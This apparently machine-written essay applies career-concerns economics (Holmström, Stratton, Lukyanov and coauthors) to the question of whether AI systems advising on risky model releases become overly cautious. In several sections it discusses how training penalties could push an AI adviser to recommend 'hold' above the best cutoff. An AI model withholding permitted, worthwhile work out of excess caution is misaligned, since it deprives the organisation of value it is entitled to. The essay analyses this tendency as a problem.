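# Reputation and caution in advice: does the career-concerns cutoff apply to AI systems that advise on risky releases?

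## Reputation, advice and the cutoff: what the question means

In economics, reputational conservatism is excess caution in advice that comes from wanting to seem competent. An adviser may recommend the safe course even when her evidence favours the risky one, because a visible failure would hurt her reputation while a missed opportunity would go unnoticed. Economists have modelled this motive since the 1980s, mainly for managers and professional experts. It is less clear whether the reasoning applies to AI systems, which developers train but do not pay.

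Suppose a company has finished a new AI model, and its safety tests have turned up some odd behaviour but nothing conclusive. An adviser reads the results and must say "release" or "hold". The adviser may be an engineer, an outside reviewer or another AI system. If the company releases the model, it and everyone else will probably find out before long whether the model was safe. If the company holds it back, nobody learns how a release would have gone.

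Release is the risky option here, meaning that people will see whether it succeeds or fails. Holding is the safe option, the fallback whose result reveals little, so an adviser who wrongly says "hold" leaves no trace of the mistake. Holding back a good model does harm too, even though the option is called safe. Outcomes are seen only when somebody takes the risky option, which is called selective feedback. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models this by letting an expert's reputation change only when a client carries out her risky recommendation and the public sees the result.

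### The best cutoff

The adviser's confidence is her own probability that the risky option would succeed. Her cutoff is the lowest confidence at which she recommends it. An adviser with a cutoff of 0.8 says "release" at a confidence of 0.85 and "hold" at 0.75.

The best cutoff depends on what the organisation stands to gain and lose. Let G be the gain from a successful release and L the loss from a failed one, both measured against holding, which has a value of zero. At confidence p, the expected value of a release is pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive when p is greater than L/(G + L), so that fraction is the best cutoff.

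Suppose a good release is worth 1 and a bad one is worth −9. The best cutoff is then 0.9. At 0.95 confidence that a release is good, releasing is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 on average, and at 0.85 it is worth 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.5. An adviser who insists on 0.97 therefore loses an average of 0.5 each time she holds back a release at 0.95. The stakes justify a cutoff as high as 0.9, so only the distance above the best cutoff counts as excess caution.

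The rule is old and general. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) proves it in a few lines for the choice of whether to treat a patient, and calls it a standard result of Bayesian decision theory. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive the same cutoff from how exams are graded. If a language model gets one point for a right answer, loses nine for a wrong one and gets zero for "I don't know", answering raises its expected score only when its confidence is above 0.9.

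*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) states the costs differently. It sets the cost of releasing a faulty answer at 1 and the cost of a review at c, and the rule is to review when the probability of a fault exceeds c. If that probability is 0.30, a review is worthwhile at a cost of 0.20 but not at 0.40. In the terms above, G is the review cost saved, c, and L is 1 − c. The best cutoff is therefore 0.8 when c is 0.20 and 0.6 when c is 0.40. A fault probability of 0.30 means a confidence of 0.7, which falls between the two cutoffs.

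All of this assumes that stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that things rated at 0.9 succeed nine times in ten. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured what happens when it isn't, using automated systems that either act or send a case for review. It counted a wrong action as ten times as bad as a review. Compared with a review, a right action therefore gains 1 and a wrong one loses 9, which again gives a cutoff of 0.9. For a well-calibrated system, this cutoff produced an average loss of 0.248 per item, close to the 0.234 from a cutoff fitted to the data. For another system, the loss was 0.99 per item, and 0.79 after a statistical correction of its confidence. So when an adviser holds too often, her cutoff may be too high or her confidence too low, and the two look alike from outside.

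### Reputation as a probability

Reputation, written ρ, is the probability that observers assign to the adviser being of high ability. They infer it from her track record, the list of her past recommendations and their known outcomes. *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) uses the same definition and points out that reputation concerns the quality of an adviser's assessments, not her honesty. It is also not a count of successful projects. The adviser in the paper's model issues warnings, and a project that fails under the standard procedure raises her reputation by proving her warning right.

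The definition fits AI systems with little change. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) defines an AI agent's reputation as the updated belief about its type given its history, which includes benchmark scores and client reviews. An AI system can have a reputation in this sense even if that reputation doesn't affect its behaviour.

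Observers revise a reputation by Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation of an outcome by how likely it made that outcome. Suppose there are two kinds of adviser. When an adviser of high ability recommends the risky option, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For an adviser of low ability the rate is 60 per cent. (These rates suit decisions with milder stakes than the release above, where a calibrated adviser with a cutoff of 0.9 would succeed at least nine times in ten.) Observers begin at ρ = 0.5, so they expect success with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The new reputation is:

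- after a success, (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.7 = 0.571;
- after a failure, (0.5 × 0.2) / 0.3 = 0.333.

On average, the outcome leaves the adviser's reputation at 0.5, where it started. A failure lowers it by 0.167 and a success raises it by only 0.071, but success is more likely, so the average is 0.7 × 0.571 + 0.3 × 0.333 = 0.5. This is true whatever the success rates are. If h is the success rate of a high-ability adviser, the average is ρh + ρ(1 − h) = ρ. The intuition is that observers who expected to raise their opinion of her later would raise it now. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected future value equals its current value a martingale.

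The same success rates give the following results at other reputations.

| Reputation before | Chance of success | After a success | After a failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.129 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.571 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.923 | 0.818 | 0.9 |

At a reputation of 0.9, a failure takes away about three and a half times what a success adds, compared with about 1.6 times at 0.1. But the larger loss is also less likely, and the last column shows that the two effects cancel, so the larger loss does not imply that eminent advisers must be more careful.

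This matters for career concerns, the motive to make observers think well of one's ability because future pay or use depends on it. If an adviser valued reputation in proportion to ρ and knew no more about the case than the observers did, a test of her judgement would neither help nor hurt her on average. *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (Lukyanov, 2025) states this as a proposition: career concerns do not make caution grow with reputation when the value of reputation is proportional, the safe option reveals nothing about ability, and successes and failures are equally visible.

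Caution can appear only if something breaks the balance, and curvature in how the adviser values reputation can do that. Lashkery and Lukyanov let their adviser value reputation ρ at 2ρ − ρ², which rises more slowly as ρ grows. Keeping a reputation of 0.5 for sure is then worth 0.75 to her, while the gamble between 0.571 and 0.333 is worth 0.738 on average, so she would rather avoid the test.

Private evidence can also create a career penalty, which is the reputation that an adviser at the cutoff expects to lose by recommending the risky option instead of the safe one. This can happen even when she values reputation in proportion to its level. The success rate of 0.7 is an average over all the cases in which she recommends the risky option, but she knows how strong her evidence is in each case. Suppose gain and loss are equal, so that the best cutoff is 0.5. If she recommends the risky option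 at exactly that confidence, her reputation will be 0.571 after a success and 0.333 after a failure, so she expects 0.5 × 0.571 + 0.5 × 0.333 = 0.452. If observers learn nothing from a "hold", holding leaves her at 0.5, so the career penalty is 0.048. Lukyanov's proposition does not include this penalty because his calculation averages over the adviser's evidence.

### How training by reward works

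An employer influences an adviser through the future pay she expects, while a developer influences a language model by changing the model itself. A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, and its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine what it writes.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard training procedure. The model responds to a prompt from a dataset, and a scorer gives the whole response a single number, the training reward. The scorer is often a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer, but for mathematics it can be an automatic check of the answer. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make responses with high rewards more likely. One prompt and one response make up an episode. In the standard set-up, the response does not affect which prompt comes next, so the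 episode has no later period in which the model could benefit from a good reputation. Developers can also train on exchanges with several turns, where an early answer can affect a later one.

Developers train a model in stages and save copies of its weights, called checkpoints, along the way. A later stage can start from a checkpoint or use text that an earlier checkpoint produced. The model that gives advice may come out of many such rounds.

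While it writes, the model has access to its prompt and the text it has produced so far, but not to a record of earlier episodes or the rewards they earned. Past rewards affect its advice only through the weights. A track record can reach the model directly only if somebody puts it in the prompt or gives the model stored notes to consult. A human adviser is in a very different position, because she remembers her failures and has a fair idea of who else remembers them.

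The training reward can still set a cutoff. If a process gives G points for a recommended release that succeeds, deducts L points for one that fails and gives nothing for "hold", it pushes the model towards a cutoff of L/(G + L). Those points may differ greatly from the organisation's real gains and losses. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If errors also lose no points, L is zero, so the cutoff is zero and guessing has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance at any confidence above zero. Such scoring encourages too little caution, even when reputation plays no part.

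### Two claims about caution

The phrase "reputational conservatism" covers two claims that are easily confused. Claim (a) is that career concerns make advice too cautious, meaning that the cutoff lies above the best one. Claim (b) is that the caution grows with reputation, so that the most respected advisers demand the strongest evidence. Lukyanov and Vlasova use the phrase for claim (b), which they also call "playing it safe at the top".

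An adviser can be too cautious without becoming more cautious as her reputation grows, and the reverse is also possible. If the best cutoff is 0.9, an adviser whose career concerns lead her to demand 0.95 throughout her working life is too cautious, but her caution does not change with her reputation. Another adviser might recommend release at 0.80 while she is unknown and at 0.88 once she is famous. Reputation has made her more careful, which helps the organisation, though she is still not careful enough.

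The claims also rest on different assumptions. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, stronger career concerns raise the cutoff only if the expert also receives a success bonus, paid only when a risky option she recommended succeeds. Without the bonus, the strength of her career concerns does not affect the cutoff. The claim that the cutoff rises with reputation depends on a separate assumption about how the harm from a failure, relative to the benefit of a success, changes with reputation. *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), a second model by the same pair, separates the claims further. There, stronger career concerns narrow the range of reputations at which an expert gives advice at all, but an expert whose high ability is almost certain still gives it.

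For an AI system, each claim needs its own test. The system could be too cautious without having any reputation to protect. Suppose a successful release earns 1 point and a failed one truly loses 9, but the developer deducts 30 for a failure during training. That penalty pushes the model towards a cutoff of 30/31, or about 0.97, even if the model has never had a track record. Its advice might look just like a nervous professional's, but the cause would be a badly chosen penalty, and the remedy would be to change it.

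Claim (b) is stronger. It requires that the model have some access to its own standing, and that training have made its recommendations depend on that standing in the predicted direction. Comparing the model's recommendations under good and bad track records would not be enough to show this, because a track record is also evidence about how far the model should trust its own judgement. A model that reads a list of its past failures has good reason to lower its confidence and hold more often. Claim (b) predicts the opposite, so this response could hide a real effect of reputation on the cutoff.

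## Holmström's cautious manager

Most models of career concerns go back to Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which he wrote in 1982 and published in 1999 with only minor corrections. He was responding to Eugene Fama, who had argued in 1980 that managers hardly need incentive contracts because they care about their standing in the labour market. Holmström found that Fama's argument holds for effort only under narrow conditions, and that when managers make decisions about risk, concern for their standing causes the incentive problem.

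In Holmström's model, no contract ties the manager's pay to results. Employers pay her in advance for each period, and competition makes them pay what they expect her to produce. They base that expectation on how able they think she is, so good results now raise her wage later. Holmström calls this link an implicit contract. A popular account from the Nobel Prize (2016) explains that companies keep to it because they would otherwise lose the employee to another company.

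The implicit contract prevents a firm from using a constant wage to make a timid manager less cautious, because other employers would bid her away if she came to look talented. A large firm can easily bear the risk of its projects, so it could otherwise pay her the same whatever happened and ask her to act in its interest. Much of a manager's talent lies in picking good investments, so each investment tests her and changes her future pay.

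### Projects that the firm can check

Suppose the manager can prove everything she says about a project. She searches a pool of possible investments that nobody else can see and proposes at most one to her superiors, who check the facts and decide. Neither she nor the firm knows whether she is talented, and both put the probability at ρ. A talented manager's project succeeds more often than an untalented one's, so the outcome raises or lowers her reputation.

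Observers know as much about the proposed project as the manager does, so the martingale property holds and the test leaves her expected reputation unchanged. A risk-neutral manager cares only about average pay, so if her pay rises in proportion to her reputation, she may as well propose the project that is best for the firm. A risk-averse manager prefers to propose nothing. She can say she found no worthwhile investment, and nobody can prove her wrong.

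Her ranking of projects also has little to do with the firm's. Suppose a manager with a reputation of 0.5 has two projects available, each with an overall success probability of 0.7. In project A, talented managers succeed 80 per cent of the time and untalented ones 60 per cent, so her reputation becomes 0.571 after a success and 0.333 after a failure, as worked out earlier. In project B, the rates are 95 and 45 per cent, so a success raises her reputation to 0.679 and a failure lowers it to 0.083. If she values reputation at 2ρ − ρ², the curved scale used earlier, doing nothing is worth 0.75 to her, project A 0.738 and project B 0.676.

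The manager's ranking doesn't depend on what the projects earn. She would like project B less than project A even if it were ten times as profitable, because others can learn more about her talent from its outcome. She prefers projects that can fail for reasons outside her control. The firm cares about the payoffs and the overall chance of success, but Holmström notes that it may value the projects she avoids if it wants to learn who is talented and place people in the right jobs.

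In this example, the manager is cautious only because of risk aversion. There is also no real cutoff, since strong evidence does not overcome the manager's caution. If everybody can see that a project is very likely to succeed, its success earns the manager little credit.

### Evidence that only the manager sees

In the second example, the manager can no longer prove what she sees. She has a single project, which gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, so the best cutoff is a confidence of 0.5. An untalented manager succeeds half the time. A talented one succeeds with probability s, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the manager sees s, and she still doesn't know whether she is talented. For a model release, a safety test that colleagues can rerun resembles the checkable projects above, while an adviser's overall reading of ambiguous results is closer to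 this case.

We can write the evidence as z = 2s − 1, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the evidence is neutral. The manager's confidence is ρs + (1 − ρ)/2, or (1 + ρz)/2, and the project's expected payoff is ρz. The firm wants her to propose the project whenever z is above zero.

Suppose observers believe that she does exactly this. The values of s behind her proposals then lie between 0.5 and 1 and average 0.75, so a talented manager's proposals succeed three times in four. Bayes' rule gives her new reputation:

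- after a success, (3/4)ρ / [(3/4)ρ + (1/2)(1 − ρ)] = 3ρ/(2 + ρ);
- after a failure, (1/4)ρ / [(1/4)ρ + (1/2)(1 − ρ)] = ρ/(2 − ρ).

If she proposes nothing, her reputation stays at ρ, because talented and untalented managers are equally likely to see weak evidence.

Her wage in the next and last period will be proportional to her reputation, so a risk-neutral manager proposes the project only if doing so does not lower her expected reputation:

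(1 + ρz)/2 × 3ρ/(2 + ρ) + (1 − ρz)/2 × ρ/(2 − ρ) ≥ ρ.

Multiplying both sides by 2(2 + ρ)(2 − ρ)/ρ and collecting terms gives

8 − 2ρ + 4ρz(1 − ρ) ≥ 8 − 2ρ²,

which simplifies to 4ρz(1 − ρ) ≥ 2ρ(1 − ρ), and so to z ≥ 1/2.

Holmström states only that the cutoff lies above zero, but it works out to exactly one half, whatever the manager's reputation. She turns down half of the projects the firm would want. These are the weaker half, so the firm loses only a quarter of the value of her information.

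The manager is cautious because private evidence creates a career penalty, not because she is risk-averse. The penalty is 0.033 for a manager with a reputation of 0.5 and neutral evidence. It disappears only when her evidence is as good as the evidence behind the average proposal, where z is 0.5.

The example therefore supports claim (a), that career concerns make advice too cautious. Whether it supports claim (b), that the caution grows with reputation, depends on whether we measure the evidence a manager requires or her confidence when she has it. Managers with reputations of 0.1 and 0.9 both require the same evidence, z = 0.5. But at that point the first manager's confidence is 0.525 and the second's is 0.725, because the same evidence deserves more trust from someone who is more likely to be talented. Anyone who recorded only their confidence would therefore see a cutoff that rises with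 reputation.

### How the caution feeds on itself

In the calculation so far, observers wrongly believe that the manager proposes every project with z above zero, when she proposes only those above one half. If they work this out, they will expect her proposals to be stronger. The evidence behind the average proposal then has a z of 0.75, so a manager whose evidence is at 0.5 is again below average.

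The same reasoning applies at each further step. If observers believe the cutoff is c, the average strength of the evidence behind a proposal is (1 + c)/2, and the manager proposes nothing weaker than that. The steps for a manager with a reputation of 0.5 are as follows.

| Cutoff that observers expect (z) | Reputation after a success | Reputation after a failure | Cutoff she then adopts (z) | Share of worthwhile projects proposed |
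|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.333 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 0.636 | 0.200 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 3/4 | 0.652 | 0.111 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| 7/8 | 0.660 | 0.059 | 15/16 | 1/16 |

Failure damages the manager's reputation more at each step. Once observers assume that she proposes only projects that look nearly certain to succeed, they expect a talented manager almost never to fail, so a single failure shows that she is almost certainly untalented. A success helps her reputation only slightly more than before, because an untalented manager still succeeds half the time.

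Holmström looks directly for a cutoff at which the manager does what observers expect. The only one is z = 1, where she proposes nothing. He compares this result to George Akerlof's "lemons" model of the used-car market, in which buyers offer a price that reflects average quality, owners of better cars withdraw, the average falls, and trade can cease. In Holmström's model, the manager withholds her weaker projects, so the average quality of those she proposes rises, but she still ends up proposing nothing.

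Complete silence is an extreme prediction, and it depends on the manager having nothing to gain from the project itself. If the manager has a direct stake in the project's success, the process can stop at a cutoff below 1. The first step is more robust because it requires only that the manager has evidence observers cannot see, that a "hold" does not lower the manager's reputation, and that pay rises in proportion to reputation.

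### What weakens the result

Holmström lists several reasons why the problem may be milder in practice, one of which is that pay may rise faster than talent. Firms give people who seem abler the larger jobs, where ability counts for more, so moving from good to excellent may be worth more than moving from poor to good. This gives a manager some reason to like risk. If pay rises with the square of reputation and she starts with a reputation of 0.5, her first cutoff in the lemons example falls from z = 0.5 to about 0.23. After observers adjust, the cutoff settles near 0.28 instead of rising to 1. She is still too cautious, but she proposes most of the worthwhile projects.

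Managers may also know more about their own talent than the firm does. A manager who thinks the firm underrates her would welcome a test, so taking a risk could be a sign of talent. In a later model by the economist Ying Chen, this effect leads managers to take too much risk rather than too little. If talented managers tend to find better projects, a manager who never proposes anything also begins to look untalented.

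The firm could also give the manager a stake in the outcome. A share of the profits would expose her to losses as well as gains, so Holmström suggests that a stock option might work better, since it pays out if the firm does well and costs her nothing if it does badly. He does not test the idea. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a different remedy. Firms can weaken the link between performance and standing, as they do when they base raises and promotions on seniority. He considers this sensible when career incentives are too strong or lead to short-sighted behaviour.

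### Pay that falls more easily than it rises

Holmström's employers compete for the manager, so her pay rises and falls with her reputation. Stratton (2026), in *Motivation Under Monopsony*, asks what happens when outside offers are rare. In his two-period example, a worker's wage starts equal to her expected output and changes only if one side can credibly threaten to end the employment. After a bad result, the employer can threaten to dismiss her, so her wage falls by the full drop in her expected output. After a good result, she can threaten to leave only if another firm has made her an offer.

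Suppose the chance of such an offer is one in four. A fall of 10 in her expected output then lowers her pay by 10, while a rise of 10 raises it by only 2.5 on average. An even gamble between the two costs her 3.75 on average, although it costs the firm nothing. A risk-neutral worker will therefore give up some output to avoid it. This doesn't depend on her having private evidence, and she would do the same with projects the firm can check.

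Stratton extends the example to a long career in which offers arrive at random, and proves that the worker always takes less risk than would be efficient. The caution disappears if the labour market is perfectly competitive, or if she and her employer can write a contract on her output or her choice of project. A rule against pay cuts would make matters worse, since the employer would dismiss her instead. By his rough calibration, scarce offers remove about 20 per cent of the reward for better performance among the strongest performers.

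The result depends on the old wage staying in force until someone has grounds to change it. If the employer and worker renegotiated the wage every period, the worker would receive a fixed share of her expected output. Gains and losses would then count equally, so she would have no reason to avoid risk. Stratton defends his assumption with evidence that wages within a job change less over the business cycle than wages in new jobs.

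Stratton (2026) shows in *A Theory of Managerial Conservatism Arising From Private Information About Job Performance* that much the same happens when other employers exist but cannot see how well the manager is doing. Her own employer sees a poor result and cuts her pay, but a good result brings no rival offers. Like the managers in Holmström's first example, managers in this position avoid actions that reveal their ability, but they do so without being risk-averse. They copy what other managers choose, prefer joint projects in which nobody can tell who contributed what, and continue existing programmes instead of starting new ones.

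On claim (b), *Motivation Under Monopsony* predicts the opposite. At a given wage, a worker with a higher reputation takes more risk, and as her reputation grows, her choices approach the efficient level. This is because one failure will not cost her anything soon if her reputation is well above the point at which the employer could demand a pay cut. Stratton cites a finding by Brogaard and colleagues that academic economists publish less after receiving tenure but shift towards riskier work. This fits the prediction, although he notes that tenure also brings new duties.

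The margin depends on her wage as well as her reputation. When an outside offer arrives, competition raises her pay to the most an employer will give, which eliminates the margin. A star whose salary has just risen to match her reputation could again face a pay cut after one bad result, so she has the same reason to play safe as a struggling colleague.

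## A cutoff that moves with reputation

Neither Holmström's model nor Stratton's supports claim (b), that the most respected advisers demand the strongest evidence. The most direct case for it comes from recent papers by the economist Georgy Lukyanov and his co-authors, but their models changed between 2025 and 2026. In the earlier ones, the cutoff keeps rising as reputation rises, while a later one implies that caution is greatest at middling reputations and almost disappears at the top.

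### One recommendation, step by step

In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov and Vlasova model a single decision, which runs as follows.

1. Observers start with a reputation ρ for the adviser.
2. The adviser sees private evidence about the risky option and forms her confidence, p.
3. She recommends the risky option or the safe one.
4. The organisation always follows a safe recommendation. It follows a risky one with probability λ, which may be higher for advisers with better reputations, and otherwise vetoes it.
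5. If the risky option goes ahead, everybody sees whether it succeeds, and observers revise the adviser's reputation. After a safe recommendation or a veto they learn nothing, so her reputation stays at ρ.

The adviser cares about the value of her final reputation. She may also receive a success bonus, b, if the organisation follows her risky recommendation and it succeeds. She has no other stake in the outcome, so the organisation's gain G and loss L do not affect her choice.

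Let U (for "up") be the value that a success adds to her reputation, and D (for "down") the value that a failure takes away. Compared with the safe option, recommending the risky one is worth

λ[p(U + b) − (1 − p)D].

If the organisation vetoes the recommendation, she neither gains nor loses, so λ multiplies the whole expression. The expression is positive when p is above

D / (U + b + D),

which is her cutoff. It has the same form as the best cutoff, L/(G + L), but with the adviser's own gains and losses in place of the organisation's. Nothing in the model makes the two agree. Her cutoff could be far too high for a harmless decision and far too low for a dangerous one.

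### Why the cutoff would rise

Suppose an adviser is exactly at her cutoff, and her reputation then improves slightly while her confidence stays the same. The organisation may now be more likely to follow her advice, but this makes no difference to her choice, because λ multiplies a bracket that equals zero at the cutoff. Only the changes in U and D matter. Recommending the risky option becomes less attractive if

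p × (change in U) − (1 − p) × (change in D)

is negative. Lukyanov and Vlasova assume that it is negative or zero, and they call this relative diagnosticity. In words, as reputation rises, a failure comes to hurt it more, compared with what a success adds. An adviser who was indifferent then prefers the safe option, and she needs more confidence to become indifferent again. Her cutoff therefore rises with her reputation, or at least does not fall.

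The proof is correct, but the result follows almost directly from the assumption. The formula implies that the cutoff rises exactly when D/(U + b) rises, and relative diagnosticity at the cutoff is the same condition written differently. So we still have to ask whether reputations behave this way.

Lukyanov and Vlasova offer two reasons to think so. Organisations follow respected advisers more often, which makes those advisers' failures more visible, and a failure reveals more about ability when the adviser's standing is high. The paper's proof rules out visibility as a cause, since λ drops out. Following an adviser's risky recommendations twice as often exposes twice as many successes as well as failures.

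They also state a stronger version of the assumption, in which the condition holds at every level of confidence, not only at the cutoff. This requires that the loss from a failure never shrink as reputation rises. Under Bayes' rule, this cannot hold over the whole range of reputations. If able advisers sometimes fail, observers who are certain of an adviser's ability will put a failure down to bad luck, so the loss must shrink towards zero as reputation approaches 1.

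### What the formula gives

The table uses the earlier success rates, 80 per cent for advisers of high ability and 60 per cent for those of low ability, and assumes that the adviser values reputation in proportion to its level. It gives her cutoff without a bonus and with a bonus of 0.05, which she values as much as five percentage points of reputation.

| Reputation | Added by a success (U) | Lost in a failure (D) | Cutoff, no bonus | Cutoff, bonus of 0.05 |
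|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.089 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.167 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.023 | 0.082 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Without a bonus, the cutoff equals the success rate that observers expect. At a reputation of 0.5, they expect 70 per cent of an adviser's risky recommendations to succeed. By the martingale property, an adviser whose own confidence is 0.70 therefore expects her reputation to stay the same on average. If she is less confident, she expects it to fall. The cutoff rises with reputation because observers expect more of advisers they think are able. Claim (b) holds here even if the adviser isn't afraid of risk.

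With a small bonus, the cutoff instead rises to about 0.60 at a reputation near 0.7 and then falls. At a reputation of 0.99, the adviser recommends risky options that she expects to fail five times in six. Without a bonus, only the ratio of D to U matters, and that ratio keeps growing as reputation rises. Adding a bonus makes the sizes of D and U matter too. Both become tiny when reputation is near 1, because observers have almost made up their minds about her, so the bonus outweighs her concern for her reputation.

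This does not contradict the proposition, because relative diagnosticity fails in the upper part of the bonus column. But the bonus is part of the same model, and Lukyanov and Vlasova recommend it for adjusting how often experts propose risky options. A fixed bonus can remove the pattern that the paper tries to explain.

### Observers who do not adjust

The calculation above keeps the two success rates at 80 and 60 per cent whatever cutoff the adviser uses. Lukyanov and Vlasova's definition of an equilibrium requires observers' beliefs to fit the adviser's actual behaviour. But when they solve for the cutoff, they treat the reputations after success and failure as given, and do not then check that the beliefs still fit.

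If the adviser receives no bonus and values reputation in proportion, observers' beliefs cannot match her behaviour. With a cutoff of 0.70, she makes some recommendations when the probability of success is 0.80 or 0.95, so more than 70 per cent of her recommendations succeed. Once observers notice this, her cutoff rises step by step, as it did for Holmström's manager, until she recommends almost nothing. The rising column in the table shows only the first step. A bonus or a direct stake can stop the rise, but the cutoff and the beliefs must then be solved for together.

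An appendix to the paper tries to derive relative diagnosticity from a standard set-up where evidence follows a bell curve and able advisers receive clearer evidence. The derivation contains a sign error that makes the reputation after a failure fall as the reputation before it rises, so a star who fails would end up with a lower reputation than an unknown who fails. Bayes' rule excludes this. In the example, an adviser with a reputation of 0.9 still has one of 0.818 after a failure, far above any unknown. In *Endogenous Vindication*, Lukyanov and Vlasova themselves prove that the reputation after a failure rises with the reputation before it, in a model where failure becomes more revealing as the expert gains trust.

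The appendix also considers only how the value of the adviser's final reputation changes, but U and D measure the difference from where she started. With both points corrected, D in the example grows until her reputation reaches about 0.59, then shrinks. Relative diagnosticity may still hold at particular cutoffs, as it does in the no-bonus column, but the appendix does not show that it holds in general.

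The same appendix also gives a case in which the assumption fails and the cutoff falls with reputation. Suppose a failure always subtracts 0.15 while a success adds 0.05 + 0.1ρ, perhaps because a further success brings an established expert much larger contracts. The cutoff is then 0.68 at a reputation of 0.2 and 0.52 at 0.9. Lukyanov and Vlasova acknowledge that respected experts would take more risk in such a profession. So even on their account, whether the cutoff rises or falls with reputation depends on how a profession rewards further success by its most respected experts.

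### Does a stricter committee make the adviser more cautious?

The paper's two versions differ on the effect of gatekeeping, meaning committees or other approval steps that make a risky recommendation less likely to go ahead. Gatekeeping does not change the cutoff in the November 2025 version, but stricter gatekeeping raises it in the version that Lukyanov and Vlasova issued through the Toulouse School of Economics in February 2026.

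The difference comes from a term missing from the 2026 version. In the 2025 version, an adviser whose recommendation is vetoed keeps her reputation and its value. The 2026 version includes what she receives if the organisation follows her risky recommendation but omits what she keeps if it does not, so in that version she loses the whole value of her reputation after a veto.

Omitting the term has a large effect. In the example above, if a veto leaves her reputation unchanged, an adviser with a reputation of 0.5 and no bonus has a cutoff of 0.70 however often the committee approves. If the term is missing, her cutoff is 0.70 when the committee always approves and 0.93 when it approves nine times in ten, and she never recommends the risky option when the approval rate is below 87.5 per cent. The omission also works against claim (b), because respected advisers face fewer vetoes and so have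 less to fear from them.

The 2025 result is therefore the right one for the model as described, in which observers learn nothing from a veto. Real committees may differ. If a veto becomes public and people see it as a sign of bad judgement, it damages the adviser's reputation, but a modeller has to derive that damage from what people learn from the veto.

### A direct stake and consistent beliefs

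*Risky Advice and Reputational Bias*, a companion paper by Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), also assumed relative diagnosticity. In 2026 they reworked it as *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*. The new version drops that assumption, gives the adviser a direct stake in the outcome and makes observers' beliefs consistent with her behaviour.

Half of all projects are good and half are bad. The adviser's evidence about a project is a number x between 0 and 1, and high values are more common when the project is good. This difference grows with the precision of her judgement, which is h if she has high ability and l if she has low ability. At a precision of 0, the evidence would be useless. For a high-ability adviser, x has density 1 + h(2x − 1) if the project is good and 1 − h(2x − 1) if it is bad. For a low-ability adviser, l replaces h in both formulas.

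Neither the adviser nor the observers know her ability, so she judges her evidence by her average precision, a = ρh + (1 − ρ)l. By Bayes' rule her confidence is

p = (1 − a)/2 + ax.

This limits her confidence to at most (1 + a)/2, even with the best evidence. An adviser whose average precision is below 0.8 can therefore never reach the 0.9 cutoff that suited the model release discussed earlier. She would always say "hold" because she has good reason to doubt her own judgement, not because of her career.

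The adviser gains g from a success and loses ℓ from a failure. These are in the same proportion as the organisation's G and L, so without career concerns she would use the best cutoff. She also values reputation at γρ, where γ measures the strength of her career concerns.

### Deriving the career penalty

Suppose she recommends the risky option whenever her evidence is at least x, and observers know this. Advisers of both abilities then say "hold" equally often, so a "hold" leaves her reputation at ρ. After a risky recommendation it becomes

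- ρ(1 + hx)/(1 + ax) if the project succeeds;
- ρ(1 − hx)/(1 − ax) if it fails.

On average, (1 + ax)/2 of her risky recommendations succeed. By the martingale property, an adviser with exactly that confidence would expect to keep her reputation. An adviser at the cutoff is less confident than that, and subtracting her confidence from the average gives a shortfall of a(1 − x)/2. Compared with the average case, she is that much more likely to end up with the reputation that follows a failure. Her career penalty is therefore the shortfall, multiplied by the distance between the two reputations and by γ. The distance is 2ρ(1 − ρ)(h − l)x/(1 − a²x²), so

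career penalty = γρ(1 − ρ)(h − l) × a × x(1 − x)/(1 − a²x²).

The penalty is positive for any x strictly between 0 and 1. In a footnote, Lukyanov and colleagues stress that it comes only from the shortfall in confidence, not from failure hurting more than success helps.

The factor ρ(1 − ρ) makes the penalty zero at both ends of the reputation scale. Observers who are sure that an adviser is able, or sure that she isn't, learn nothing from one more outcome. The factor x(1 − x) makes the penalty zero if she always recommends the risky option or never does.

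At her actual cutoff, the penalty must equal what she expects to gain directly from the risky option:

career penalty = (g + ℓ) × (p − best cutoff).

Lukyanov and colleagues prove that this equation has exactly one solution above the best cutoff if the best cutoff lies within the range of confidence she can reach. This proves claim (a) for an adviser who is neutral about risk and wants the same projects as the organisation. Unlike Holmström's manager, she doesn't fall silent, because her direct stake in good projects outweighs the career penalty once her evidence is strong enough.

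### Caution that peaks in the middle

The paper does not trace how the cutoff changes with reputation, but this is easy to do with its equation. Let g and ℓ both be 1, so that the best cutoff is 0.5. Let the precision be 0.9 for high ability and 0.1 for low ability, and let γ be 4, so that raising her reputation from 0 to 1 is worth four successful projects to her.

| Reputation | After a success | After a failure | Cutoff | Worthwhile projects held back | Success rate of risky recommendations |
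|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 0.057 | 0.507 | 7% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.593 | 0.326 | 0.553 | 21% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 0.772 | 0.535 | 0.563 | 19% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.537 | 9% | 72% |
| 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.504 | 1% | 73% |

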